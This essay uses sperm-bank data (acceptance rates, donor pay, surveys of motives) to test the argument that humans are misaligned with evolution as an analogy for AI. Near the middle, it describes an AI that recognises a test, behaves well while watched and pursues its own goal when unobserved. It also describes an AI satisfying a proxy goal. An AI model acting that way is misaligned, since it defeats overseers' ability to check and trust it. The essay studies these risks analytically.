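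A sperm donation makes the donor's own genes more common but adds almost nobody to the species, because the recipient can usually pick another man instead. Judging by the size of the species, Cannell can therefore say, consistently, that the rarity of donors is no failure. But that changes the subject of the sperm-bank argument from what people want to how many of them there are.

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in a published dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). As evidence that some people seek fitness, Cannell cited men who go to great lengths to father children by sperm donation, sometimes for trivial pay and sometimes at the risk of prison. TekhneMakre agreed that these men mostly or probably count but said there are very few of them. He did not accept Cannell's other example, Elon Musk, who has many children, and asked how many sperm donations Musk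 could make if he actually tried.

Cannell also argued that a brain running on 20 watts doesn't have enough power to calculate fitness and does better by pursuing well-chosen proxies. This is a good reason not to work out the reproductive consequences of every meal, but a weaker reason not to donate sperm, because the effect of donating on fitness is easy to calculate.

TekhneMakre eventually stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no plans for them to be misaligned with. He proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. The new term avoids the old objection that the analogy treats evolution as a person, and it does not affect the evidence from sperm banks.

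Cannell and TekhneMakre never agreed about what counts as evidence. Cannell would consider only what has already happened, and dismissed predictions that people will one day abandon their genes as circular. TekhneMakre replied that what people say and feel they want today has also already happened, and that it shows what they will do when they have more power. A man's indifference to sperm banks is evidence of this sort, although it has not harmed the species so far.

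### What the observation supports, claim by claim

A commenter on Cannell's post tried to sort out the disagreement by separating claims of different strength. In outline they are:

1. A system that learns from a reward for X will not necessarily want X.
2. Such a system cannot possibly want X.
3. If its makers take no special care, such a system will probably fail catastrophically to achieve X at all. (The commenter left the probability blank for readers to fill in.)
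4. If the system wants some Y that is closely related to X, it will still end up producing plenty of X.

The commenter supported the first claim with the example of egg and sperm donation. Most people have never heard of inclusive fitness, and those who have often don't donate, even when they know that donating would raise it. The second claim is false, because the world is so large that someone almost certainly does explicitly want to maximise their fitness.

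For the third claim, the commenter guessed Soares would say 90 per cent or more for advanced AI. The commenter's own figure was about 50 per cent for the kind of AI they expected, and they would not give a general figure without knowing how the system learns. They did not think human evolution helps to estimate the figure. People today plainly do much better than failing to reproduce at all. The fourth claim depends on X and Y, and the commenter thought it often fails badly when a powerful system can reshape the world, because the system will find situations in which X and Y differ.

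Later in the exchange, the commenter said that humans could have been much closer to fitness maximisers than they are, for instance if men were "paying their life savings" to donate. Cannell preferred to stress that they could have been much further away, if nobody cared about their children or kin. The commenter saw no conflict between these points. The price claim shows a large gap between people and fitness maximisers, but people's love for their own children shows that the gap could be much larger. The argument about AI depends on how much a gap the size of the human one would matter.

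Kaj Sotala made a similar distinction in the discussion of his post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* (2023). He did not object to the weak argument, that a trained system's behaviour may change by some unknown amount in new conditions, but he rejected the strong one, that the human case shows AI behaviour will change catastrophically by default. The rarity of sperm donors supports only the weak argument, because the strong one also requires a reason to think that small or moderate differences in goals become disastrous in a powerful mind.

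### The 2025 book and the step to catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares tried to supply that reason in the online resources for their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It. They were answering readers who think that people's fondness for children shows humans to be in line with natural selection. They make the price claim and a comparative version of the queue claim, saying that people compete for promotions and places at Ivy League universities "far more than they jockey for opportunities to donate". They add that birth rates have fallen in every region since 1950, and in the most industrialised regions from roughly three or four children per woman to two or fewer.

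The comparison with Ivy League universities improves on Pinker's point about the missing queue and partly answers Randall. Those universities also reject nearly everyone who applies, yet applicants spend years preparing, so poor odds don't keep people away from things they want badly enough. Men might stay away from sperm banks because the odds are bad and they place little value on the reward, but the argument already claims that they place little value on it.

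Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that cared about kindness the way people care about genetic fitness would invent things that are to kindness what birth control is to fitness. It would satisfy its own version of the goal and leave out whatever humans had valued in it. They concede that a few AIs might care a little about humans, but expect this would mostly go badly for us too.

A commenter called TurnTrout had objected to this kind of step in the 2022 thread. Soares had argued that the best outcomes for two slightly different goals often differ greatly when a powerful mind pursues each to the limit. TurnTrout imagined a copy of himself that was identical except that it valued coffee at $40 a month. By Soares's reasoning, he and the copy should become badly misaligned if either gained great power, which seems absurd.

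The coffee example shows that some differences in values are harmless, but the coffee drinker shares all of TurnTrout's other values and adds only one, which barely conflicts with them. People's values seem further from fitness than that, judging by the chances to increase it that they turn down. A better parallel would be a copy who agreed with TurnTrout about coffee but gave little weight to most of what he cares about. People's neglect of sperm banks can't settle which kind of copy AI training is likely to produce, because that is a question about AI training.

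### The 2026 critique

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, argues that even poor direct evidence about AI is better than an analogy with evolution, now that researchers can train AI systems and observe how they behave in unfamiliar situations. The critic accepts that twenty years ago a broad analogy may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI, but compares relying on it now to estimating the casualties of a particular war, already under way, from the average of all wars.

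In the post, the critic also objects to how AI writers describe fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares had asked whether people care about their genes as distinct from passing on some of their traits. The critic answers that selection concerns heritable traits, not molecules of DNA. If the number of molecules mattered, an animal could raise its fitness with almost no effort by storing extra copies of its genome in every cell. Animals don't do this, and it would lower their fitness if they did. So a parent who wants to pass on traits wants just what selection favours. The critic adds that most people want a future populated by people like themselves, and to that extent they are fairly well aligned with the task of propagating their genes.

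The point about molecules is right, and it counts against the thought experiment in which parents replace their children's DNA. It does not affect the sperm-bank argument, because a donor's child inherits both his traits and his DNA, and a man who refuses to donate gives up both. The claim about people's wishes for the future also helps less than it appears to, because healthy human children are much alike in body and mind. If a man only wants there to be people like himself in the future, his neighbours' children will satisfy that wish. Selection favours the variants that distinguish him from his neighbours, and he could spread those by donating.

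The critic's remaining objection resembles Pope's. Selection produces a genome, from which a brain grows in an unpredictable environment, whereas AI training directly produces the mind that people will use. It may be nearly impossible to write an abstract goal into a genome so that every adult reliably holds it. If so, selection's failure to do this is very weak evidence that engineers will fail at an easier task. The critic accepts only a minimal version of the evolution argument, that a process which selects for something can produce a mind with other goals. This is the first of the four claims from 2023, and sperm banks still support it.

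One commenter replied that evolution was only an example of a more general argument. Good performance in training doesn't show how a system achieves it, so we can't infer much about how the system will behave in new conditions. If that is the real argument, the sperm bank is a vivid illustration of it and a single case proving that behavior can change when conditions do.

### Mismatch as an excuse and as a warning

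Mismatch explains well enough why men don't respond to sperm banks, but this is no reason to worry less about AI, because AI-risk writers predict a failure of the same kind. A commenter on Sotala's post described it as drives staying the same while their consequences change with the environment. An AI that behaved well throughout its training might have a goal that merely coincided with good behaviour there, and its makers would find out when conditions changed. A capable AI would also change conditions itself, as people did when they invented contraception and frozen sperm.

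Sotala answered that the human record is less alarming than it sounds, because people in new conditions still mostly act on motives their ancestors would recognise. We can easily follow Homer and Gilgamesh, and most people still want children. This is reassuring if one hopes that an AI will keep the motives it had in training, but it does not help if those motives were never the intended ones.

An unfamiliar method doesn't always stop people from acting on a motive, either. The same commenter on Sotala's post observed that people had no means of eradicating a disease for most of history and then, very quickly on an evolutionary timescale, eradicated smallpox. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death were old motives. Vaccination is at least as strange by ancestral standards as a sperm bank, but people took it up because it offered something they already wanted.

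An AI with the intended goal could likewise keep pursuing it in conditions that its training never covered. Engineers trying to build such an AI have one advantage over selection, because they can look ahead. Foragers had no sperm banks, so selection could not favour those who would use them, but the strawberry robot's trainers can take it out after dark and see where it throws. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* gives two reasons why this may not be enough. Trainers can't think of every way the world might differ from training, and a clever enough robot might recognise the test, put its strawberries in the bucket that night, and wait until nobody was watching to pursue its own goal.

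## The ordinary man who never applies: what donating costs and yields

Step 2 of the argument is that donating sperm lets a man have more children with little trouble. This is plainly true for a man if a bank has accepted him and recipients like him. But almost all the men whose inaction is used as evidence have never applied, and a man considering it doesn't know whether a bank will accept him or recipients will like him. Whether applying is worthwhile for him depends on his odds of success and on how much trouble he must go to before he learns the result.

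### From the web form to the freezer

Cryos International, a sperm bank based in Aarhus, recruits donors in Denmark and the United States by the same procedure. *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men* (Pacey, Pennings et al., 2023) describes the steps as they stood in 2018 and 2019. An applicant first fills in a form on the bank's website, giving his age and address and choosing whether children may later learn his name. If he passes that check, he gives a sample at the bank, which freezes and thaws it. The thawed sample must contain at least five million moving sperm per millilitre, so a man who could conceive a child through sex may still fail.

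Applicants next fill in a long medical questionnaire. The bank rejects men who report having injected drugs or paid for sex, and men with a family history of conditions such as psoriasis or Huntington's disease. Those who pass have a medical consultation, which includes a psychological interview with a nurse, and then give blood and urine samples. The bank tests these for infections and for 46 inherited disorders. Finally, each man signs a separate consent form for every country where he will let the bank use his sperm.

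He starts donating only after this. British clinics normally want him to donate once a week for three to six months, according to *Donating your sperm*, a guide from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses them. Almeling, quoted in *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, an essay that recommends that intelligent men donate sperm as a form of charity, found that American banks generally wanted weekly samples for a year and told donors to abstain from sex for two days before each one. Under that abstinence rule, a man who donates twice a week has few days left for sex.

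Clinics also hold the frozen samples back in case the donor had an infection too recent to detect. Care Fertility, a British chain, keeps them for at least three months and then calls the donor in for repeat tests (*Sperm donation*). Cryos repeated its tests every 90 days for sperm going to the European Union and every 180 days for sperm going to the United States. It paid donors only after certifying their samples as safe to use, and paid rejected applicants nothing.

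After all this, a recipient still has to choose him. Cryos's director, Ole Schou, once told a Danish newspaper that the bank had more redheaded donors than recipients wanted. In Britain, according to older figures in HuffPost UK's *500 UK Sperm Donors Have 6,200 Children Between Them*, clinics typically used a donor's sperm to treat six women, and nearly a fifth of registered donors were never used.

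### Pay, names and limits in three countries

Cryos paid about €65 to €70 per ejaculate in Denmark and the United States in 2018 and 2019, and more to men who let children learn their names. British law allows clinics to cover only donors' reasonable expenses, normally with up to £45 a visit. British donors should normally be over 18 and under 46.

A child conceived from a British donation can learn the donor's name, date of birth and last known address at 18. Danish law lets the donor decide whether to be anonymous, and Cryos gave its American applicants the same choice. Colorado has since barred donors from staying anonymous once the child turns 18, as New Lines Magazine's *The end of anonymity in sperm donations* reports.

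In Britain, clinics may use one man's sperm for no more than 10 families, though each family may have several children by him. Denmark's limit is 12 families, according to The Ribbon Box's *Known, anonymous or open ID?*. Neither country's limit applies to sperm that a bank sends abroad. The United States has no legally enforceable national limit, as the Donor Conception Network, a British charity, points out. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine recommends no more than 25 children per donor in a population of 800,000, according to BioEdge (2026). If his children were spread evenly across the country, one man could have more than 10,000 within that guideline.

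The limits still allow a popular donor to have many children. The Star's *Why are sperm donors having hundreds of children* (2025) reports on one whose sperm led to at least 197 children, some of whom inherited a gene that causes cancer. It also quotes Sarah Norcross as saying that many donors don't know banks can lawfully use their sperm in many countries. A Texan donor quoted in *The Morality of Sperm Donation* had heard from his bank that five children was a safe estimate and more than ten was very rare. He later found that some donors had dozens. A man who declines to donate, believing he would have five children, may be turning down many more than that, but we can only judge his wishes by the number he believes.

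### How many the banks reject, and how many give up

Pacey and colleagues, all Cryos employees or members of its advisory committee, reported the outcomes for all 11,712 men who applied to the bank in 2018 and 2019. The bank obtained usable sperm from 444 of them, or 3.79 per cent. The rate was 6.53 per cent in Denmark and 1.03 per cent in the United States.

About 55 per cent of the men withdrew, missed an appointment or stopped replying. The bank rejected about 40 per cent: 17 per cent over their health or a failed test, 12 per cent on the first form and 11 per cent because too few of their sperm survived freezing.

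The acceptance rate therefore understates the chances of a man who badly wants descendants, because he would not give up. We can estimate his chances by leaving out, at each stage, the men who left of their own accord. Of the men who got a decision, about 81 per cent passed the first form, 78 per cent the semen test, 32 per cent the questionnaire, 90 per cent the consultation, 82 per cent the laboratory tests and 92 per cent the final checks before release. Multiplying these gives

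0.81 × 0.78 × 0.32 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.92 ≈ 0.14,

or about one chance in seven.

This is probably somewhat too high, since it assumes that the men who left would have done as well as those who stayed. More than half of the American withdrawals came after the men had passed the semen test and received the questionnaire. Pacey and colleagues suggest that some of these men had habits they preferred not to disclose, in which case the bank would have rejected many of them. The odds also differ by country. Among men who received a decision, the bank accepted 13 per cent in Denmark and under 3 per cent in the United States.

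Martin Randall, commenting on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, put acceptance rates at 1 to 10 per cent. The Cryos figures fall within that range, as does the rate at a Newcastle clinic that accepted 3.63 per cent of 1,101 applicants between 1994 and 2003. Other banks have been much less strict, or have counted differently. Pacey and colleagues cite rates of 15 per cent in Nigeria, 23 and 33 per cent in two Chinese studies, and 32 per cent in a 1989 American study. They suspect that the lower Chinese figure leaves out men who failed a first check. If Cryos had counted only the men who came in for a semen test, its rate would have been 7.4 per cent.

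### Children per applicant and hours per child

The number of children an applicant can expect is the acceptance rate times the average number of children per accepted donor. Schou has said that the average Cryos donor will have 25 children. With an acceptance rate of about 4 per cent, that makes about one child per applicant.

Schou gave his average to the press more than a decade ago, and British records suggest a much lower one. HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026) counts about 21,400 babies born through IVF, about 13 per cent of them from the patient's own eggs and donor sperm. Another 760 babies came from donor insemination, which makes about 3,540 in all. About 800 new sperm donors registered that year. If both numbers stayed level, each donor would average about 4.4 British children. Clinics had imported the sperm of over half of these donors, who will often have children in other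 countries too. At Newcastle's acceptance rate, the British average would be about a sixth of a child per applicant.

He must set the hours against this. Accepted donors in Newcastle made 45 deposits each on average, according to BioEdge's *Clinics face crisis over sperm donation figures*. Suppose each takes two hours with travel, or 90 hours altogether, and suppose that screening takes ten. Charging every applicant the full ten hours is harsh, because most leave or fail long before the end. The time per expected child is then

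(10 ÷ children per applicant) + (90 ÷ children per accepted donor).

| Applicant | Chance of acceptance | Children if accepted | Children per applicant | Hours per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryos, both countries | 3.79% | 25 | 0.95 | 14 |
| Cryos, Denmark | 6.53% | 25 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Cryos, United States | 1.03% | 25 | 0.26 | 42 |
| Cryos, a man who never gives up | 13.7% | 25 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Britain, at Newcastle's rate | 3.63% | 4.4 | 0.16 | 83 |

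Even the highest of these figures, 83 hours per child, is about two weeks of full-time work. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* estimates that raising a child to middle-class standards costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Raising a child also takes far more than 83 hours. So donating requires little of the donor, as step 2 claims, although the typical applicant can't expect many children from it.

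Poor odds of acceptance are a weaker excuse for not applying than they seem, because they reduce the effort a man can expect as well as the number of children. If he fails the semen test, he loses an afternoon but never makes the 45 visits.

### If every man applied

These calculations are for one more man joining today's applicants. The results would be very different if every man applied, because recipients want a limited number of babies. The British figures imply about 670,000 births in 2024, including about 340,000 boys. If all the boys born in a year grew up to apply and demand stayed the same, they would have about 3,540 donor-conceived children between them, or one for every hundred men. Since most of those children would have been born anyway with another donor, the average gain would be close to zero.

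This is a problem for Pinker's picture of men lining up around the block. A fitness maximiser would look at the length of the line before he joined it. Suppose that every man in Britain would give 100 hours for an extra child brought up elsewhere. Men should then keep applying until the hours they spend are worth as much to them as the children they can expect. Screening takes ten hours for each applicant, and 800 donors spend 72,000 hours donating, so

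10 × applicants + 72,000 = 3,540 × 100,

which gives about 28,000 applicants a year. That is only about one man in twelve, although all of them want the same thing. If each would give 1,000 hours, which is about half a working year, the same sum gives about 347,000 applicants, or practically every man.

British clinics recruit 300 to 400 new donors a year from within Britain. If they accept men at Newcastle's rate, roughly 10,000 apply each year. That so few apply is good evidence that most men don't strongly want extra children, but most men with only a weak wish for them would not apply either. We can also infer little about any particular man who doesn't apply, since he may think that others have taken the places.

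Scarce places strengthen the price claim, because men who badly wanted them would bid against each other. If a man expected 25 children from donating at Cryos and valued each at only $500, he should value a place there at $12,500. He could pay several thousand dollars for it and still feel well compensated for his 100 hours. Instead, Cryos would have paid him about €3,000 for 45 samples.

### What the banks are paying for

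Still, a bank can't sell its places to the highest bidder, because it needs men whose sperm survives freezing, whose family medical history is clean, and whom recipients like. The price it pays donors is therefore evidence only about men who could pass screening. But few of those men would need to compete for places before banks could stop paying. At 25 children each, about 140 new donors a year could father all of Britain's donor-conceived babies.

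Banks also need donors to finish the process. Of the 604 men whom Cryos approved to start donating, 120 withdrew or stopped replying before it could release any of their sperm. By then it had tested each man for dozens of diseases, so losing one in five must be expensive. Paying only after the final tests gives a donor a reason to come back for them, even if he would have started without pay.

A bank might also worry about an applicant who was desperate for descendants. In HFEA's *Our Director of Strategy and Corporate Affairs, Clare Ettinghausen, comments*, the regulator defends its limit on payment by warning that money could tempt donors to make claims about their health or genes to get in. A man who would pay thousands to spread his genes would be tempted to do the same. A careful bank might therefore prefer a student who wants the money to a man who offers to pay, so the fact that banks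 don't charge donors doesn't quite prove that nobody would pay.

Britain shows roughly what happens when donors are paid almost nothing. A few hundred new men still come forward each year for their expenses, but that isn't enough to meet demand. Imports made up 57 per cent of new donors in 2024, up from 33 per cent in 2014, and the BBC's *Sperm donor cash rises by £10 as UK faces shortage* reports that expenses rose to £45 during a shortage. Part of the gap comes from recipients' preferences rather than men's reluctance, since some recipients import sperm because they want more choice or can't find a British donor of their own ethnicity. Even so, in a country of nearly 70 million people, too few suitable men want extra children enough to give up an hour or two a week for them.

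### Later contact, partners and the law

Besides giving up his time, a donor may one day hear from a dozen strangers who are his children, and they may contact his family too. In Britain, more than 11,400 adults will have the right to contact their donor by 2030, according to New Lines Magazine. A promise of anonymity no longer protects a donor well, because a child who takes a home DNA test may be able to identify him if he or a cousin has also taken one. *Evolving minimum standards* (Janssens, 2015) reports on a meeting of experts who already assumed that children could potentially identify any donor.

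Some men clearly mind being identifiable. Applications to the Newcastle clinic fell from about 175 in 1994 to 25 in 2003, according to the Progress Educational Trust, and fell most steeply from 2000, when people were already discussing an end to anonymity. But the UK as a whole did not run out of donors after the law ended anonymity in 2005. HFEA's *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022) reports about 400 new sperm donors a year in the early 1990s, and about 400 a year from within the UK since 2012. At Cryos, where men could choose, 41 per cent of applicants agreed at the outset to let children learn their names. These men were also more likely to become donors, although the extra pay for being identifiable may have attracted some of them.

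A partner may object as well. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* quotes a donor who said that more than one woman had refused to date him because of it. A fitness maximiser would have to take only this drawback seriously, because losing a partner could mean losing the children he would have had with her. He would weigh that risk against the children he expected from the bank, and might sensibly decide to wait. But the risk does not apply to a man who has no partner, or whose partner doesn't mind. In Newcastle, 62 per cent of accepted donors had no partner.

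The legal risk is small for men who use a clinic. A donor at a licensed British clinic is not the child's legal parent and owes no support. A man who donates privately may be the legal father, and he can't sign that status away even if the mother agrees. A clinic donor could face legal action if he hid a serious condition and a child inherited it, but this risk doesn't apply to honest donors.

Together, these drawbacks make it quite reasonable for an ordinary man not to donate, but they don't support the claim that he maximises his fitness. If he stays away because he dreads being contacted by the children in 18 years' time, he cares more about his peace of mind than about having several extra children, and a fitness maximiser would not. But he might still care about those children a fair amount if he would find the contact really painful.

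### Why so few men find out

The drawbacks of donating also don't easily explain why most men never find out whether a bank would take them, since a man can have his sperm tested without fathering a child or facing a claim on his time 18 years later.

More men apply to donate sperm than the argument might suggest. About 2,900 men a year applied to Cryos in Denmark in 2018 and 2019, and, judging by the figures from Pacey and colleagues, about 1,150 a year came in for a semen test. Only about 35,000 boys a year were born in Denmark in the 1990s. If few men apply twice, and nearly all the applicants grew up in the country, then about one Danish man in twelve eventually applies to this one bank, and about one in thirty gives a sample. Step 3 of the argument is that hardly any men take the chance to donate. Hardly any do become donors, but rather more try, at least where a famous bank is nearby.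 Pacey and colleagues suggest that some men in the United States apply only to get a free semen analysis, because American health insurance covers male infertility poorly.

Most of the rest have probably never considered donating. *Feasibility of an altruistic sperm donation program in Canada* models whether unpaid donors could meet the country's demand. It assumes that only a quarter of men aged 21 to 40 would know that donors are needed, that 15 per cent of those would be willing, that 3 per cent would turn up, and that 1.3 per cent would pass the medical checks. If each percentage applies to the men left after the previous step, 4.3 million men supply about 63 donors. These are guesses, but the first matters for the argument because a man who has never thought about sperm banks hasn't decided against donating.

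This excuse has limits, because people who badly want something usually look for ways to get it. Couples who can't conceive, for example, soon learn a lot about fertility clinics. Nearly every man has heard of sperm banks and could find an application form in a minute. A man who has never looked can hardly have been longing for more children this way, though he may not have decided against having them.

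Some men may prefer not to know what a sperm bank's tests would show. Thirup, Skytte and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*, interviewed 19 men whom Cryos had rejected in Denmark. Ten were very disappointed, and six took it as a sign that they weren't good enough. Five learned something that made them seriously worry about their health, their fertility or their children. One man in his twenties, rejected for poor semen quality, was "almost stunned" and wondered whether he would ever be able to have children.

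For most of the 19, the distress lasted only days or weeks, so the harm was small. They had volunteered from among the 188 men the researchers contacted, so they may not be typical. But their reactions suggest why a man with no particular wish to donate would avoid finding out about his fertility. Someone whose main aim was to have descendants would want to know early, while he still had time to see a doctor or start a family sooner. The young man who was almost stunned instead decided to put off further tests for about four years, until he and his partner were ready for children.

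## What accepted donors say they want

Men who donate sperm are the obvious candidates for exceptions to the argument. If they donate to spread their genes, at least some men value inclusive fitness. If they do it for money or out of kindness, the argument is stronger than the number of donors suggests, because even the men who donate do so for other reasons.

When researchers ask donors about their motives, donors usually say they want to help people who can't have children, earn money, find out whether they are fertile, or have offspring. How often they mention having offspring depends a good deal on how researchers ask.

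### Rating a motive and naming one

Graham, Freeman and Jadva (2019), in *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men donating sperm*, surveyed men who had started donating at the London Sperm Bank, Britain's largest, between 2010 and 2016. Of the 576 men the bank emailed, 168 replied. They rated a list of possible motives from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). The median rating for "to pass on my genes" was 4, so at least half of the men who rated it gave it a 4 or 5. Helping others had a median of 5 and payment a median of 3.

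*Motivations of Sperm Donors* (Nikou, Won and colleagues, 2020) sorted the reasons given by 586 American donors, up to three each, into money, passing on genes, a general wish to help, and a wish to help that came from personal experience. Money was among the reasons of 381 men (65 per cent), and 162 (28 per cent) gave only a wish to help. That leaves at most 43 men (7 per cent) who gave passing on their genes as a reason and did not also mention money.

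The two results are compatible, because a man rating a list of reasons can call them all important, whereas a man giving his own reasons has to pick. The second method comes closer to measuring how much he would give up for an extra child, which is what matters for the argument. But Nikou and colleagues left out donors whose reasons fitted none of the four categories, which presumably excluded any man who only wanted to know his sperm count.

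Interviews in Denmark gave equally mixed results. For *Experiences and attitudes of Danish men who were sperm donors* (2023), Lou, Bollerup and colleagues interviewed 23 men who had once donated at Cryos. All of them mentioned helping people, and many had been students who found it an easy way to earn money. The researchers report only one whose motive was to reproduce his genes. He thought that all humans want to multiply, which is doubtful given that the researchers report no such motive for the other 22. But of the 19 rejected applicants whom Thirup and colleagues interviewed, nine gave passing on their genes as a primary motive. Both groups were small and consisted of volunteers. The former donors were also recalling their motives after more than a decade, and 16 of them now had children, compared with four of the rejected men.

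### Wanting an heir and wanting many

Some of the nine had nearly given up on having a family because of their age or lack of a partner. A man in his forties thought it would be nice if someone turned up in 18 years wanting to know where their DNA came from. Another didn't want to be a parent but liked the idea of a biological heir who might search for him. Fairfax Cryobank's *Why do donors choose to donate* describes American donors who don't expect to raise children and want to know that their genetic line won't end with them.

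One or two children would satisfy a wish like this. A fitness maximiser would value the twentieth child as much as the first, if both had the same prospects. In the earlier inequality, these men may have a high *w* for the first child and a *w* close to zero after that. They can truthfully say that passing on their genes is very important to them without caring how many children they have. Many men who never donate may feel the same way and consider the children they have at home enough. The American donors' ages fit this reading. Those whose main motive was passing on their genes had a median age of 30, compared with 26 for the others, and a man of 30 is more likely to have begun wondering whether he will have a family.

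One of the Danish applicants, who had red hair, did talk about spreading his genes. He thought the genes for red hair were becoming rarer and felt a duty to pass them on. He was also the only one of the 19 who was relieved when Cryos turned him down, because the application had made him feel like "a bunch of data".

### What a donor who wanted many children would do

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate for as long as the bank allowed and then look for another way to donate. He would dislike limits on the number of children per donor, at least for himself. He would gladly take the money, but he would keep donating if the payments stopped.

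Few bank donors behave like this. In a survey of 168 donors in London, 41 per cent thought there should be a limit on the number of children born from one donor, 37 per cent thought there should not, and the rest were unsure. Some of those who opposed a limit may have been thinking of the shortage of donors. Only four of the 168 said they had donated anywhere else. The true number could be higher, since the bank's own staff sent out the survey and a man who was exceeding the British limit had reason not to mention it. Most of the former donors in Denmark had stopped because donating was no longer convenient, for instance because they had moved or started a family, though the bank had ended a few contracts.

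### Donors who use websites

Sperm banks may attract men who want the money and turn away men who want children too much, so accepted donors' answers could understate how common the wish for descendants is. If so, the wish should be more common among donors on connection websites, where donors and recipients find each other and no bank pays or screens anyone.

*Online sperm donation* (Freeman, Jadva and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 383 men who had registered as donors on Pride Angel, a British site with members in many countries. Seventy of them had fathered at least one child through the site, and Graham and colleagues later compared these 70 with the London donors. The table gives the median ratings.

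| Motive | London Sperm Bank donors | Website donors with a child | All website donors surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help others | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pass on my genes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Have children/procreate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Confirm my own fertility | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Financial payment | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| I don't want children myself | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The website fathers cared much less about money than the bank donors did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they cared about passing on their genes. The website fathers rated having children somewhat higher overall, although the medians were equal (*p* = 0.011). This is weak evidence, because Graham and colleagues compared 14 motives. If the motives were independent, chance alone would produce at least one gap that large about one time in seven.

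The website fathers also gave more weight to not wanting children themselves, which seems to contradict the wish to procreate. Graham and colleagues suggest that "having children" can mean either passing on genes or helping to raise a child. According to the sperm-bank argument, hardly any men want the first without the second.

The website fathers' behaviour sets them apart more clearly than their ratings do. At least 38 of the 70 had also donated through another site. But 63 per cent restricted who could have their sperm, compared with 17 per cent in London who would have liked to, and 46 per cent thought the number of children per donor should be limited. Many of these men used their greater control to be choosy, whereas a fitness maximiser would be choosy only about things that affected how many descendants he had.

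Many men on the site may have wanted sex instead. Of all those surveyed, 44 per cent said they would prefer to donate by "natural insemination", meaning sex with the recipient. But 94 per cent of those who had fathered a child had used artificial insemination, and Freeman and colleagues suspect that recipients filter out men with other intentions. Insisting on sex would therefore be a poor way to have more children, though it might be expected of men with the drive for sex that Pinker describes.

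### Losing anonymity or pay

In one survey taken before Britain ended donor anonymity in 2005, over half of the 43 donors said they would stop donating if they could no longer be anonymous. In a Danish survey cited in *Feasibility of an altruistic sperm donation program in Canada*, 67 per cent said the same. The donors who would stop may want some genetic children, but they want their privacy more.

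Graham and colleagues report that British donor numbers fell briefly and then rose quickly. Perhaps the men who objected left and clinics replaced them with men who didn't mind, or perhaps many objectors stayed. We can't tell which from the total numbers. The London donors, who all joined after the change, had an average age of 33 when surveyed, and only 17 per cent had children, although observers had expected the new donors to be older married men with children. Donors on the website had an average age of 39, and 74 per cent had children.

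There is less evidence about what happens when banks cut pay. A few of the former Cryos donors stopped because they were unhappy with changes to their pay, but a man who wanted more descendants would not have stopped for that reason. The Canadian feasibility study cites research in which 32 per cent of donors said they donated purely for money, so a bank that stopped paying would probably lose many of them. In the American sample, donors born in each successive decade mentioned money more often and a general wish to help less often.

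Publicity also does not reliably recruit men who would donate if asked. In 2014 a charity and a fertility centre in Birmingham used a government grant to set up a National Sperm Bank to relieve the British shortage. It recruited eight donors and closed within two years.

### The "Nobel" sperm bank

Pinker counted the donors to the sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners among the few people who really strive to spread their genes. The businessman Robert Graham opened the bank, called the Repository for Germinal Choice, in California in 1980 because he feared that the less intelligent were outbreeding the intelligent. It paid donors nothing and produced about 215 children before it closed in 1999. The journalist David Plotz began tracking down its donors in 2001 for the online magazine Slate.

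Robert Graham approached more than two dozen laureates who lived in California, and only three gave sperm. Two withdrew when the press took an interest. The third, the physicist William Shockley, admitted his involvement but never donated again. The bank's first director, Paul Smith, then tried younger scientists. He told Plotz that he had asked about 100 men and that perhaps six to ten had agreed.

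These refusals are better evidence than an ordinary man's failure to apply. The scientists knew about the bank and knew they were wanted as donors, because its director, Smith, asked them in person. He would even travel to collect the sperm. The refusals are still imperfect evidence, since Smith supposed that some of the men had had vasectomies or knew of a condition that would rule them out. Others had wives who said no, and some thought he was a Nazi.

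According to Smith, the men who agreed to donate were mostly civic-minded and shared the founder's worries about the gene pool. One, who held 17 patents, thought his donations did more for society than any of his inventions. He evidently thought well of his genes, but he valued spreading them as a public service. If he had come to believe that another man's genes would do society more good, he would have had reason to let that man donate instead, whereas a fitness maximiser would not.

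A businessman in Slate's *“The Entrepreneur” Speaks* was even less eager to spread his genes. He told Robert Graham that the project was pointless, and agreed to donate only after about three months of flattery and guilt, with encouragement from a girlfriend who hoped it would make him want a family. He then donated about five times a year for roughly a decade, while Graham complained that such a popular donor ought to give more. In about 1987 he heard that he had three or four children. He may have ended up with far more descendants than most men who long for them, but he never asked again and said he "really did not care".

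One donor does fit Pinker's description. *What ever happened to the children spawned from the 'Nobel Prize' sperm bank?*, Selinger's review of Plotz's book, describes him as a Nobel laureate's unemployed son whose only goal in life was to have as many offspring as possible without supporting them. He was one of four donors Plotz found. Four men are too few for an estimate, but enough to show that Pinker was wrong to treat the bank's donors as a group intent on spreading their genes.

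### What donors may leave out

Plotz was so puzzled by the donors' explanations that he applied to Fairfax Cryobank himself. In *The Genius Factory*, Plotz (2005) says he already had two children, did not want to donate, and had promised his wife that the bank would never use his sperm. But after two months without a reply he was "desperate to be chosen", and he was delighted when the bank told him his sperm count was well above average. He dropped out before giving another sample. A survey that listed only money, kindness and passing on his genes as motives would have missed what he enjoyed about applying.

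Donors may also give the answer that sounds most respectable. Graham and colleagues warn that some men may have rated helping others highly for this reason. Wanting more copies of oneself sounds vain, so surveys may well understate this motive. Women may find it even harder to admit. *Psychosocial aspects of identity-release gamete donation* reports that egg donors mention spreading their genes less often than sperm donors do, although an extra child adds just as much to a woman's fitness.

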